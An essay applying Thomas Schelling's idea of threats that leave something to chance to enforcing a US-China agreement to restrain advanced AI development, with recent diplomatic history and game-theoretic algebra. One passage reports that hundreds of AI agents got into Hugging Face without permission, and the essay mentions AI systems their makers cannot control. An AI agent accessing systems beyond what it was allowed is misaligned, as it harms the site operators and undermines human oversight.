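# Threats That Leave Something to Chance as a Way to Enforce AI Restraint

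## Restraint agreements and the threat to resume racing

In a restraint agreement, rival powers agree, formally or tacitly, to limit the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Restraint by the United States and China would matter most because they lead the field. The alternative is racing, which means developing advanced AI as fast as possible to get ahead of a rival, with less care for safety. A race can also harm the winner. A laboratory in a hurry may release a system that breaks into other people's computers, or build one that its makers cannot control, and the harm would not be confined to one country. Both governments could therefore be better off holding back together than racing, but each could still be tempted to cheat while the other holds back.

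If two rivals agree to restrain AI development and one breaks the agreement, the obvious penalty is for the other to resume racing, but that would hurt both. Nuclear strategists faced a similar problem during the Cold War, and one of their answers was to threaten a risk of catastrophe instead of catastrophe itself. It is an open question whether this would work for AI, and no known agreement uses it.

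### How things stand in December 2026

No binding agreement between the two countries limits how far or how fast either may develop AI. They have only a series of talks and an emergency line.

The White House announced two results of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September: a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel through which each government could contact the other about AI incidents. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI.) The two sides had already held a first conversation about AI during trade talks in New York, with Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in the lead, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, which reported on a Chinese Commerce Ministry briefing.

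The channel is still mostly an outline. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks on its own) getting into websites in either country without permission. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models had recently done something like that to Hugging Face, an American AI platform. Triolo added that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. All of this concerns accidents and attacks, and none of it limits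 what anyone may build. The American side wants to keep it that way. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quoted Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, insisting that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said in a speech that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The main publicly described result on AI is narrower. Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. The understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control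 of military SI*, and neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). It would govern the use of AI in war but not its development. Bessent said the understanding has nothing to do with the contest for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

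The Chinese account of the meeting was warmer but no more specific. In it, China promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for joint work against safety risks and for AI to stay under human control.

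The dialogue was due to meet again by November. The Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN) gave the date as the 27th and said preparations were running through the trade talks. There seems to be no public account of that session, so it is unknown whether it took place or what it yielded, and there is no sign of a later agreement. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency there, hopes for an AI "pact" at its own summit in November 2027. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico, said that few people know what form the pact would take and that it would need American and Chinese consent. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suspects that September's modest results are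 close to the most the US-China relationship can bear, VOA reported.

### What an agreement might limit, and who could enforce it

A limit has to apply to something outsiders can count. For AI the usual candidate is computing power, because training the strongest models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which sit in large buildings and use a great deal of electricity. An agreement could cap the computation used in any one training run, or the number of chips a company may gather in one place. It could also restrict the use of AI systems to design their successors, or the release of models with dangerous skills such as hacking. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, have drafted a treaty along these lines.

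Even chips are harder to count than they seem. Before the American government tightened its export rules in November, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips (The Straits Times, *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*). Inspectors who visited only data centres in China would miss the rented share.

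Even if the counting works and reveals that one country has cheated, no international body could do much about it. The United States and China can both veto resolutions in the United Nations Security Council. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no police. When the court ruled in 1986 that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua, the American government had already walked out of the case, and it later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. China rejected an international tribunal's ruling on the South China Sea in 2016. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted by VOA, and although a different president might not, the United States would still have its veto.

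That leaves self-help. Under the law of treaties, a state may suspend a two-party treaty once the other party has seriously breached it, and in arms control this has been the penalty that mattered. In 2014 the American government accused Russia of violating the 1987 treaty under which both had given up ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. No one could fine Russia. After five years of complaints the United States left the treaty and was free to build such missiles itself. An AI agreement would probably work the same way: the main thing a cheater has to fear is that the other side stops holding back. (A government might also try to sabotage the cheater's data centres, as some writers on AI expect, but that brings dangers of its own.)

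### Why a threat to race is hard to believe

Deterrence means threatening a cost to keep someone from doing something. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished it from compellence, which means using a threat to make someone do something or stop something they have already begun. A government that wants to deter can state its threat and wait. If the threat works, nothing happens, and the other side can pretend it never meant to act. Compelling is usually harder. The threatener has to set a deadline and often has to start hurting the other side before it gets its way, and the other side has to back down in full view.

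A restraint agreement could need both deterrence and compellence. Before any breach, each government wants to deter the other from starting a forbidden training run. After a breach, it has to compel the other to shut the run down, and perhaps to destroy a model that a cheater could copy onto a few disks and hide. It is therefore important that the threat prevents the breach in the first place.

A threat deters only if it is credible, and it is credible to the degree that the other side believes the threatener would carry it out. A threat to resume racing has a credibility problem. Under a restraint agreement, each government is both a threatener, trying to prevent a breach, and a would-be cheater, tempted to commit one. Suppose the threatener announces that it will race if the other side cheats, but the other side cheats anyway and the threatener finds out.

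Once one government has cheated, resuming the race will not undo the breach. It will bring back the danger that led both governments to sign the agreement, and the threatener's own population will be exposed to that danger too. The cheater does not want an all-out race either, so both would rather settle the matter, for example with an apology and stricter inspections. A government considering cheating can foresee this. It expects to keep most of what it gains and suffer very little in return, so the threat does not deter it.

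Game theorists call this patching-up renegotiation. After a breach, both sides agree to drop a punishment that would hurt them both. For example, two villages share a lake where the fish are running out. Each promises to fish only three days a week and threatens to fish every day if the other breaks the rule. In June one village sends its boats out at night and sells the catch, and the other finds out. Carrying out the threat would empty the lake by autumn and leave both villages hungry, so when the cheaters offer the next morning to return to three days, the wronged village accepts. The cheaters keep the money from the fish, and both villages have seen that cheating went unpunished, so someone will probably break the rule again in July.

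Some punishments survive renegotiation. The economists Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin worked out the conditions in "Renegotiation in Repeated Games" (1989), mainly by making the punishment benefit the side that imposes it. If two villages share a lake and a village that cheats must stay ashore for two weeks while the other fishes alone, the wronged village has no reason to end the punishment early. Under a similar AI agreement, the cheater would halt its largest training runs for some months while the other side continued. This is a better punishment than a mutual race, and an agreement might well include it, but it depends on the cheater stopping. If the cheater refuses, the other side must again choose between a race it dreads and giving way.

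A threat to resume racing is less believable the more the government making it fears the race. At the moment, either government could easily convince the other that it is willing to race, because both are doing so. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes Trump telling reporters on 20 November, "Whoever wins SI wins." A government that thinks this way can make a believable threat to race, but it has little reason to sign a restraint agreement. The governments most likely to sign are those that have come to see racing as a danger to themselves, and a cheater would doubt their threats to enforce the agreement by racing.

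Leaders sometimes punish at their own expense, out of anger or because voters demand it, and a government that expects many more disputes may accept a loss now to be believed later, so a would-be cheater could not be sure of a quiet settlement. Still, examples of governments being drawn towards patience are easy to find. In November the American Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in rented data centres abroad. China's Commerce Ministry said that this violated understandings between the two presidents and warned of countermeasures. It could have retaliated simply by letting its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in chips and military equipment, expire. Instead it extended the pause on 24 November. The Straits Times quoted a researcher at the ministry as saying "We're having some patience" and adding that action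 was still possible. This was a trade quarrel, and Xi had other reasons for calm, among them a party leadership congress in 2027. But a would-be cheater on an AI agreement would be counting on roughly this kind of patience.

One proposal is to threaten a chance of renewed racing rather than the certainty of it. A breach would set off a process that neither government fully controls and that might end in a slide, meaning a return to racing that no government fully decides on. The proposal rests on Schelling's argument that a threat nobody would carry out on purpose can still deter if defying it creates a real chance that things get out of hand.

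## Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling (1960) named this kind of threat in a short chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. He was writing about the Soviet Union and nuclear weapons, but a government trying to enforce a restraint agreement faces much the same problem. The United States had promised to protect places such as West Berlin, if necessary by a war that would destroy American cities too. Soviet leaders had good reason to doubt that any president would start such a war.

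Schelling began with the ordinary rule that someone threatening an action that would hurt both sides should say that he will act, not that he may. Someone who says he may act admits that he is still free to choose, so the other side will try to guess what he will prefer when the time comes. Since the punishment would hurt him too, they can easily guess that he would rather not carry it out. If they go ahead and he does nothing, he confirms their guess, though he has not been caught bluffing. For this reason governments often try to give up their freedom to choose. American troops stood in Europe as a "trip wire". A Soviet attack would run into them and bring the United States into the war whether it wanted to enter or not.

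An AI agreement under which each party "may resume unrestricted development" after a breach would break the ordinary rule that a party must threaten that it will act, not that it may. The right to suspend a treaty after a serious breach has the same weakness, since the wronged state can choose not to use it.

Schelling then described an exception, in which "may" is honest because the final decision is not entirely the threatener's. He phrased such a threat as "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure." The uncertainty has to come from something the threatener does not control, such as an accident, another country's interference, a flaw in how a government reaches decisions, or a process that nobody fully understands. The other side can no longer feel safe just because it knows what the threatener would prefer.

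### Inadvertent war

His leading example was a war that nobody plans. Suppose Soviet leaders notice that whenever they put pressure on another country, the United States puts its bombers and missiles on alert and the Soviet Union does the same. During an alert each side worries that the other will strike first, so a false alarm or one officer's panic is more likely to start a war. This danger rises when the Soviet Union applies pressure and falls when it stops. Even if Soviet leaders were sure that no American president would choose nuclear war over a small country far away, they would still have reason to fear an unplanned one.

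No one has to announce a threat of this kind. It is a by-product of precautions that both sides would take anyway, and it applies even to places that nobody has promised to defend. Schelling offered it as an explanation to people who doubted that America's official threats could stop minor aggression and were puzzled that the Soviet Union had not caused more trouble. It may be the right explanation, though he could not separate the threat's effect from the many other reasons a government might have for caution.

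The threat also remains credible after it is defied. If a government says it will certainly retaliate and then does not, its next threat is less credible. But if Soviet leaders estimate that a crisis will raise the chance of war from very small to not so small, go ahead anyway, and no war follows, Schelling argued that they have learned little, just as a person who survives one round of Russian roulette should not conclude that the game is safe.

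Suppose a player thinks a six-chambered revolver is equally likely to hold one bullet or none, and he spins the cylinder before each pull. He should put the chance of a bullet at about 45 per cent after surviving once and about 14 per cent after surviving ten times. Likewise, a single breach of an AI agreement that led to nothing worse than diplomatic protests would be only weak evidence that the danger was small, but a long run of such breaches would be good evidence.

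Schelling (1960) wrote in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that decisions cause wars, and that an accident can only trigger a decision. A meteor that looks like a missile on a radar screen is dangerous mainly if somebody believes he could lose his own missiles by waiting to make sure. A government whose weapons would survive a surprise attack can wait, and its enemy, knowing this, can be calmer too.

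So the chance in these threats works through frightened people who have to choose in a hurry, and is not much like the roll of a die. This also means that some of the best protections against accidental war, which Schelling wanted, weaken the threat, because a crisis is less frightening when both sides can safely wait. In an AI agreement, an emergency line that helped two governments tell accidents from attacks would make an unwanted race less likely, and so make the prospect of one a weaker deterrent.

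### Limited war and the series of trip wires

The other main case was limited war, in which the two sides hold back some of their weapons or confine the fighting to one area. Schelling pointed out that a limited war between great powers raises the risk of all-out war in ways that neither side can entirely prevent, whereas strategists usually described the path to all-out war as a sequence of deliberate decisions. A threat to fight a limited war is therefore a threat of both direct harm, such as casualties and lost territory, and a greater risk of all-out war for both sides. The added risk can deter even when the threatener expects to lose the limited war.

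Schelling gave three reasons for preferring a threat that leaves something to chance over a threat of certain all-out war. First, it is a smaller threat and so suits smaller offences. Second, if the enemy misjudges the threatener and attacks anyway, both sides face only a risk of war, which the enemy can still reduce by withdrawing. Third, the threatener may have misjudged the enemy, who might be reckless, or unable to stop an ally or an operation already under way. A threatener who had threatened certain war would then have to start it or lose credibility, but after threatening one chance in twenty, "we can hold our breath", with odds of nineteen to one that general war will not follow.

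That last reason would matter in an AI agreement, where a government might fail to stop one of its own laboratories. But reducing the threatener's risk also reduces the enemy's, and Schelling warned that too much safety could make the threat ineffective. He had used simple algebra in the previous chapter to work out how large the chance needed to be.

Schelling treated the American troops in Europe as a graduated series of trip wires, each connected to a chance mechanism, rather than a single wire that either set off a general war or failed. The daily probability of an explosion rose as the enemy moved from one wire to the next. An attacker who crossed the first wire unharmed would not have exposed a bluff, because he would run some risk every day he stayed there and more if he crossed the next.

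Schelling thought this might explain what happened at Quemoy, a small island just off the Chinese coast that the government in Taiwan held and Communist China shelled in 1958. Even if the Chinese and the Russians believed that the Americans would do everything they could to keep a war small, and intended to do the same, they could still have been deterred by the thought that no one fully understands how small wars become big ones. Schelling wrote only that "one can argue" this, and gave no evidence of what leaders in Beijing or Moscow had thought.

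A government cannot raise the risk just by talking about it. Schelling wrote that it would be absurd to tell an enemy that one was 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today. The government has to do something that leaves everyone less sure the war will stay under control, such as bringing in a new weapon, breaking a limit that both sides had observed, or taking on a headstrong ally. Schelling suggested that the losing side in a limited war may do better to keep the risk of all-out war moderate but above zero than to follow the usual advice and make sure the war stays limited.

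Later work has complicated the idea that risk can substitute for military strength. In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, Schram models mathematically how conventional forces affect both the balance of power and the length of a war, and therefore the likelihood of an accidental nuclear exchange. He finds that a country that takes the nuclear danger into account may need larger conventional forces than it otherwise would. Even in the field for which Schelling designed such threats, a risk of escalation does not always let a government rely less on other means of deterrence.

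### Threats that start before the other side gives way

Chance matters even more for compelling than for deterring, because a government that wants to compel often has to start the punishment first. In Schelling's example, I park across your road and you threaten to ram me unless I move. The collision is still your choice, so I can sit and wait. To compel me, you have to arrange things so that you will hit me unless I move.

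A threatener cannot start a punishment that would kill both sides at once and then stop when the other side complies, but it can do this with a risk of disaster. Schelling's example was two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to tip the boat over and drown them both unless the other rows, the other will not believe him. If he starts rocking the boat so that it may tip over, the other may well start rowing. This works only if the boat is in real danger of tipping over.

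The size of such a threat therefore depends partly on how long it lasts. Schelling imagined a threat under which both sides run a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe every week until the enemy gives in. He loosely compared this to doing steady damage worth 1 per cent of the disaster every week. After ten weeks the chance that the disaster has happened is nearly 10 per cent, and after a year it is about 41 per cent. A weekly risk that is bearable for a fortnight may be unbearable for a year, so the threatener has to consider how quickly the other side could comply. This could be a problem in an AI agreement, because a laboratory might be able to shut down a forbidden training run in an afternoon but need months to prove to a suspicious rival that it had done so and had kept no copy of the model.

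This is why a threat meant to compel has to be small per unit of time. A deterrent threat that is larger than necessary does little harm if it works, because nobody carries it out. A threat meant to compel starts before the other side has had a chance to obey, and if it is too large, it may destroy both sides first. In the preceding chapter, Schelling described a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver floors the accelerator and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. He needs a speed that frightens the hitchhiker but will probably leave them both alive for the few seconds it takes the hitchhiker to obey.

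Schelling wrote that the ideal instrument would be a little black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, with odds the Russians know, and if the wrong number comes up, the box sets off a total war. The owner shows them that it will keep running until they meet his demands and that he cannot stop it. He never has to claim that he would start a war himself, which is the part of an ordinary threat that nobody believes. Schelling added in a footnote that the more automatic the device is, the less reason the enemy has to test its owner's nerve.

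Schelling also described something closer to what a government might do. The Soviet Union had crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956. Suppose a European country with a few nuclear weapons orders the Russians out of Hungary and threatens them with terrible damage. The Russians ignore the threat because carrying it out would be suicidal. Suppose the country instead sends one missile a day over the Soviet Union, with a random device that explodes its nuclear weapon somewhere unless the Russians shoot it down first. Some days nothing gets through, and other days a bomb may go off over a city or empty land. The Russians may believe the country will do everything it can to avoid total war, but with bombs going off and their own forces responding, they cannot be sure anyone knows how to avoid it.

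Schelling meant this only as an analogy, to show the risk in actions where it is less obvious. If the Soviet Union closed the roads to West Berlin, the West might send an armoured column to reopen them. The column might accomplish little by itself, but it would create a risk of war that the Russians could end by letting it through.

### The brink as a slope

In the 1950s, American newspapers used "brinkmanship" to mean going to the edge of war to get one's way. The word suggests a cliff where a person can stand firmly at the edge and decide whether to jump. Standing there would not frighten anyone roped to him, because he does not want to jump.

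Schelling described the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery towards the chasm. The slope is irregular, so neither the person on it nor anyone watching can tell how much more dangerous the next few steps will be. He may fall however hard he tries not to, and drag his adversary down with him. Brinkmanship, on this view, is deliberately creating a recognisable risk of disaster that one does not completely control. A government lets the situation get "somewhat out of hand" because the other side may find that intolerable and give way.

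In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling gave the subject a longer chapter, "The Manipulation of Risk", and used a modified game of chess to explain how chance changes a contest. He added a new outcome, disaster, in which both players lose heavily. It happens if one player's knight and the other's queen are both across the middle of the board. The player who crosses first is safe, since the opponent will not make a move that is certain to ruin them both. Schelling then changed the rule so that when both pieces are across, the referee rolls a die, and disaster follows only if a one comes up. If both pieces are still across after the next move, the referee rolls again.

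Under the new rule the second player may still cross, because a one-in-six risk may be worth running. Both players are then in danger, and each hopes the other will retreat. The advantage goes to whoever will tolerate the risk longer, whereas when disaster was certain it went to whoever crossed first. Schelling called international crises a "competition in risk taking", and the political scientist Robert Powell later modeled such contests mathematically.

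The side that broke the rules can therefore use a chance threat just as the side enforcing them can. A cheater that feared a return to racing less than its rival did could continue its forbidden training run and wait for the rival to back down.

### When keeping the enemy guessing is a bluff

Schelling only partly agreed with strategists who say that a government can keep the enemy guessing instead of promising to retaliate. If a government says that it may or may not defend a neutral country, depending on what suits it at the time, the statement is likely to look like a bluff. The only uncertainty is what the government will choose, and the enemy can guess that it would rather not defend the country, especially if he takes it a little at a time. If the government instead puts troops in or near the country, and becomes so entangled that it does not know itself whether it could stay out of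 a fight, the enemy faces real uncertainty.

Schelling argued that even an orderly government with cool-headed leaders and working equipment may not know what it will do, because it is an imperfect system for making decisions. Several people take part, and they disagree about the enemy's intentions. The result may depend on who is present or on whether somebody has finished a study. An official acting on delegated authority may not choose what the president would have chosen. Governments cannot settle every constitutional question in advance, and the need for secrecy limits how much they can prepare.

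Schelling's line between bluff and real uncertainty may still be too sharp. The political scientists Pauly and McDermott argue in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023) that a threat can leave something to chance even when the leader chooses whether to carry it out and nothing outside him is random. A leader in full control of his nuclear weapons would be irrational to use them if he expected massive retaliation, but he might do it anyway out of anger or bias.

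This fits Schelling's own remark that decisions cause wars, and it means that doubt about a leader's choice can sometimes be genuine. But the threat then depends on what the other side thinks of one person's temperament, and a leader who wants to look dangerous has an obvious reason to fake that temperament. Troops in the path of an attack are harder to fake. A threat that relied on a president's anger at being cheated might also end with his term, a drawback in an AI agreement meant to last for decades.

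### What a chance threat needs

Schelling did not draw up a list of conditions, but his cases imply five.

The risk has to be real, because the other side can always doubt a government that only says a crisis might get out of hand. In Schelling's rowboat example, the person starts rowing because the boat is actually rocking.

The danger also has to be visible to the side it is meant to influence, because a danger that nobody notices cannot prevent a war, though it can still start one. Governments are bad at making this danger visible because they do not like to admit that they might lose control of events. Schelling thought the danger did not need to be stated. That may be true of nuclear alerts, which both sides had learned to fear, but a government might not see a breach of an AI agreement as the start of something uncontrollable unless it was told.

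Such a threat works only if defiance raises the risk. In Schelling's first example, the Soviet leaders have a reason to hold back because pressing their neighbours makes war more likely. If two powers were equally likely to slide back into racing whether or not anyone cheated, perhaps because their companies were pushing for it, the risk would be alarming but would give neither a reason to keep its word.

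Compliance has to lower the risk again, or the other side gains nothing by giving in. The black box stops when the Russians meet the owner's demands, but real crises may be harder to stop. In his article on accidental war, Schelling worried about two countries that are both on extraordinary alert. Each is safe from attack while it stays on alert and exposed if it relaxes first, so the danger can continue after the original quarrel ends. He proposed that they arrange to relax in step. A renewed AI race might have the same problem, since each government would want to see the other's laboratories slow down before it slowed its own.

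Finally, the threatener must not be able to end the risk at will, or the other side may simply wait for it to do so. Schelling preferred risks that only the enemy's withdrawal could end, though he allowed that a risk the threatener can also end can still be useful. It creates a contest of nerves that the threatener might win, whereas without any risk the defiant side wins if nobody acts.

This condition is probably the hardest to meet for AI. The black box works because its owner cannot reverse his decision. After a breach of a restraint agreement, both governments might want to call off the race, and together they would control most of the resources for it, including the chips, the permits and much of the money.

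## How large the chance must be

A threatened chance of renewed racing can be too small to deter cheating, or so large that the government making the threat would do better without it. Schelling worked out both limits in "Randomization of Promises and Threats", the chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* just before the one on threats that leave something to chance. He wrote about threats in general, so applying his algebra to an AI restraint agreement extends his work. Nobody has measured the quantities required, so any numbers given for AI are only illustrative.

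Schelling began by asking why anyone would want a smaller threat. A promise that is larger than necessary is wasteful because the promiser has to keep it, but a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out, however large it is. A government that was certain its threat would work could therefore threaten all-out racing, with no element of chance. A smaller threat makes sense only if something may go wrong.

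### The smallest chance that deters

Schelling's game has two players, and in an AI version three outcomes matter:

| Outcome | Would-be cheater gets | Threatener gets |
|---|---|---|
| The would-be cheater complies | 0 | 1 |
| It cheats and nothing happens | 1 | 0 |
| It cheats and racing resumes | −X | −Y |

Each side has its own scale, on which getting its way is worth 1 more than letting the other side have its way. X and Y are the losses from racing on those scales. If X is 4, the would-be cheater would lose four times as much from a race as it would gain by getting away with cheating, both compared with keeping the agreement. Because the scales are separate, a loss of 4 may do more harm to one side than to the other. The sizes of X and Y depend on what each government thinks a race would do to it.

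A fractional threat is a commitment to carry out a punishment with a stated probability below one. Let π be the probability that cheating leads to the slide. A government that cheats then has a chance of 1 − π of getting 1, and a chance of π of getting −X. On average it gets

(1 − π) × 1 + π × (−X) = 1 − π(1 + X).

If it complies it gets 0, so cheating does not pay when this average is below 0, which means when

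π > 1/(1 + X).

To deter cheating, the chance of a race must exceed 1/(1 + X), where X is a government's loss from racing as a multiple of its gain from cheating. The denominator, 1 + X, is the full drop from getting away with cheating to being in a race, so the larger the drop, the smaller the chance needed. If X is 1, the chance must be more than one in two. If X is 19, it must be more than one in twenty. If a government would lose only half as much from racing as it would gain from cheating, the chance must be more than two in three.

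The minimum chance follows almost directly from the definition of X. If X is 4, a government is indifferent between keeping the agreement and taking a gamble with a four in five chance of cheating unpunished and a one in five chance of a race. The algebra is therefore sound, but it is hard to learn the value of X for a real government, because the government has a reason to pretend that racing does not worry it.

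### Two reasons to keep the chance small

First, the other side may cheat despite the threat. Schelling allowed that the threatener might have misjudged its rival, that the threat might never have got through, or that the rival might be unable to comply or already committed to the forbidden act.

Let P be the probability that the threat fails for any such reason. With probability 1 − P it works and the threatener gets 1. With probability P the other side cheats, and the threatener gets 0 if nothing follows and −Y if the slide does, or −πY on average. Putting these together, the threatener can expect

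(1 − P) − PπY.

If it makes no threat, the other side cheats and the threatener gets 0. The threat is therefore worth making only if the average is above 0, which gives a ceiling:

π < (1 − P)/(PY).

The second danger is that the punishment comes even though nobody has cheated. Schelling's examples were a gun that goes off before the burglar can surrender and a guard dog that bites passers-by. The driver who speeds up to frighten his hitchhiker runs the same risk. Schelling assumed that the risk of an accident grows in proportion to the threat, as it would if a dog fiercer with intruders were also fiercer with passers-by.

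Call the proportion a. If cheating would bring the slide with probability π, the slide happens by mistake with probability aπ. Leaving aside the first danger, the threatener now gets 1 with probability 1 − aπ and −Y with probability aπ. The average, (1 − aπ) − aπY, is above 0 only if

π < 1/(a(1 + Y)).

In both cases the threatener's average payoff falls steadily as π rises. Once the chance is above the floor, raising it further doesn't discourage any more cheating, but it increases the expected loss whenever something goes wrong. The best threat is therefore just above the floor.

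### An example

For illustration, suppose X and Y are both 4. The floor is then 1/5, or 0.20. If the threat has a 30% chance of failing (P = 0.3), the ceiling is 0.7/1.2, or about 0.58. If the danger is instead an accidental slide, half as likely as the one that would follow cheating (a = 0.5), the ceiling is 1/2.5, or 0.40.

Threatening certain racing would be a mistake in either case. With P = 0.3, the threatener would expect 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, which is worse than letting the other side cheat. If it threatened a 0.21 chance of racing instead, it would expect about 0.45. With the accidental slide, it would expect −1.5 from threatening certain racing and about 0.48 from threatening a chance of 0.21.

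Setting the chance too low hurts the threatener much more than setting it too high. If the chance is 0.21 when 0.20 would have been enough, the threatener loses about a hundredth of a point. If it is 0.19, the other side gains slightly by cheating, so it cheats, and the threatener ends up with an average of −0.76. A government that could not set the chance precisely would want to leave a margin above the floor.

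Schelling treated the two dangers separately, but an AI agreement would face both. An accidental slide may come first, and if it does not, the threat may still fail. With the same numbers, either danger alone leaves a comfortable range of workable threats, but together they lower the ceiling to about 0.204, barely above the floor of 0.20.

This calculation also uses an assumption of Schelling's that favors the threatener. The floor stays at 0.20 only if the accident strikes before the would-be cheater has chosen, so that the risk is the same whether it complies or cheats. That fits a hitchhiker who has a few seconds to react, but not an agreement meant to last for years. A government that complies with such an agreement still faces the risk of an accidental slide, which makes compliance less attractive. If compliance only halves the chance of the slide, the floor rises to 0.33. That is below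 the ceiling of 0.40 for accidents alone but above the ceiling for both dangers together, which is about 0.24 on this reading.

### When no chance will do

A workable threat exists only if the ceiling is above the floor. When the danger is that the threat fails, this requires P/(1 − P) to be less than (1 + X)/Y. If X and Y are both 4, threatening certain racing is worthwhile as long as P is below 0.20. Between 0.20 and about 0.56, only a fractional threat is worth making. Above about 0.56, no threat is worth making, because the other side is too likely to cheat regardless of the threat.

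With Schelling's floor, the condition for accidents is that a must be smaller than (1 + X)/(1 + Y). If the two sides dread a race equally, this holds whenever the slide is less likely by accident than after cheating. The condition becomes harder to meet as the threatener's dread grows. If X stays at 4 but Y is 9 and a is 0.5, the ceiling drops to 0.20, the same as the floor. So the government that fears racing more than its rival does has the least room to use this kind of threat, and it may also be the one that most wants the agreement.

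If both governments come to think of a race as a catastrophe, so that X and Y are 99, the floor falls to 1 per cent, and the ceilings fall to 2.4 per cent for P = 0.3 and 2 per cent for a = 0.5. There is still a workable range, but somebody would have to keep the chance of a catastrophe between 1 and 2 per cent. Nobody could check afterwards whether they had succeeded, because in nearly every case no catastrophe would happen.

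Schelling pointed out that he had made a rather special assumption, that the probability of a threat failing is the same however large the threat is. This fits a world with two kinds of burglar, one who steals for money and stops if the chance of prison is high enough, and one who steals for fun and cannot be stopped. If burglars vary more gradually in how easily they are deterred, a bigger threat deters more of them.

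Governments probably vary smoothly as well, or at least a threatener's uncertainty about them does. Suppose the threatener thinks X is equally likely to be 4 or 1.5, and that Y is 4. A chance just above 0.20 stops the government only if X is 4, which gives the threatener an expected payoff of about 0.1. A chance just above 0.40 stops it in either case, which raises the expected payoff to 1, provided there are no accidents. A threatener that is unsure where the floor is may therefore do better to aim well above its best guess.

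### Why not a smaller, certain penalty?

Schelling remarked that a fractional threat is much like threatening a smaller punishment that is certain. If the punishment is a fine that both players have to pay, π can be either the chance that they pay all of it or the share that they are certain to pay. Someone who has only a grenade can make a threat comparable to one of tear gas by threatening a small enough chance of an explosion.

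In the example where X and Y are both 4, a one-in-five chance of a race is equivalent to a certain penalty that takes away the cheater's entire gain and lowers the threatener's payoff by 0.8. If such a penalty exists, why would anyone risk a race?

A smaller penalty is usually a better threat than a chance of a race. As Schelling noted, a fractional threat reduces the harm to both sides in the same proportion, while a smaller penalty can fall more heavily on one side. Suppose trade restrictions would harm the cheater slightly more than cheating helped it, and harm the threatener by only 0.3. With P = 0.3, the threatener's expected payoff would be 0.61, compared with 0.46 for a one-in-five chance of a race. The threatener could also lift the restrictions if the accusation turned out to be wrong, but it might not be able to undo a race.

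The case for threatening a chance of racing depends on there being no penalty of the right size, which may be true for AI. If a government thought that a lead in AI would be worth more than most of its foreign trade, no ordinary sanction would cancel the gain from cheating. It is also unclear whether a government could limit itself to a fifth of a full race. It could answer a breach with one forbidden training run of its own and then stop, but its rival might reply with two. If that danger is real, even the threat of a limited response carries some chance of a full race. Schelling wrote in a footnote that chance may enter a threat whether the threatener wants it to or not.

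The other possible advantage is credibility, which his comparison of sizes leaves out. A slide that really is outside the threatener's control can happen without anyone deciding on it, unlike a guaranteed penalty, which somebody has to decide to impose.

### The missing commitment

Calculating the required chance does not put the slide outside the threatener's control. Schelling explicitly assumed that the threatener is committed to the threat and that the other side knows it. In an AI agreement, most of the problem is making that assumption true.

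If the threatener announces a one-in-five chance of racing, the other side cheats, and a fair draw comes out as "race", the threatener can obey the draw and get −4, or ignore it and get 0. It would have faced the same choice after threatening certain racing. A smaller chance means it faces this choice less often, but does not make it any more willing to race when it does. The other side can work this out beforehand, so a government that holds a lottery but remains free to disregard the result makes no more of a threat than one that simply says it will race.

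A would-be cheater may be unsure whether the threatener would obey the draw. The chance that counts is then the announced chance multiplied by the chance of obedience, as the would-be cheater sees it. If X is 4 and the would-be cheater puts the chance of obedience at 50%, the threatener has to announce a chance above 0.40 to exceed the floor of 0.20. If the would-be cheater puts it below 20%, even announcing that racing is certain is not enough.

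The same multiplication means that a government may not need a lottery. If it threatens to race for certain and its rival thinks there is a one in four chance that it will follow through, the rival faces a 0.25 chance of racing, which is enough when X is 4. A leader's unpredictable temper can therefore replace the lottery, as Pauly and McDermott argued about nuclear threats. But the size of the chance is then whatever the rival believes, so the government cannot set it just above the floor.

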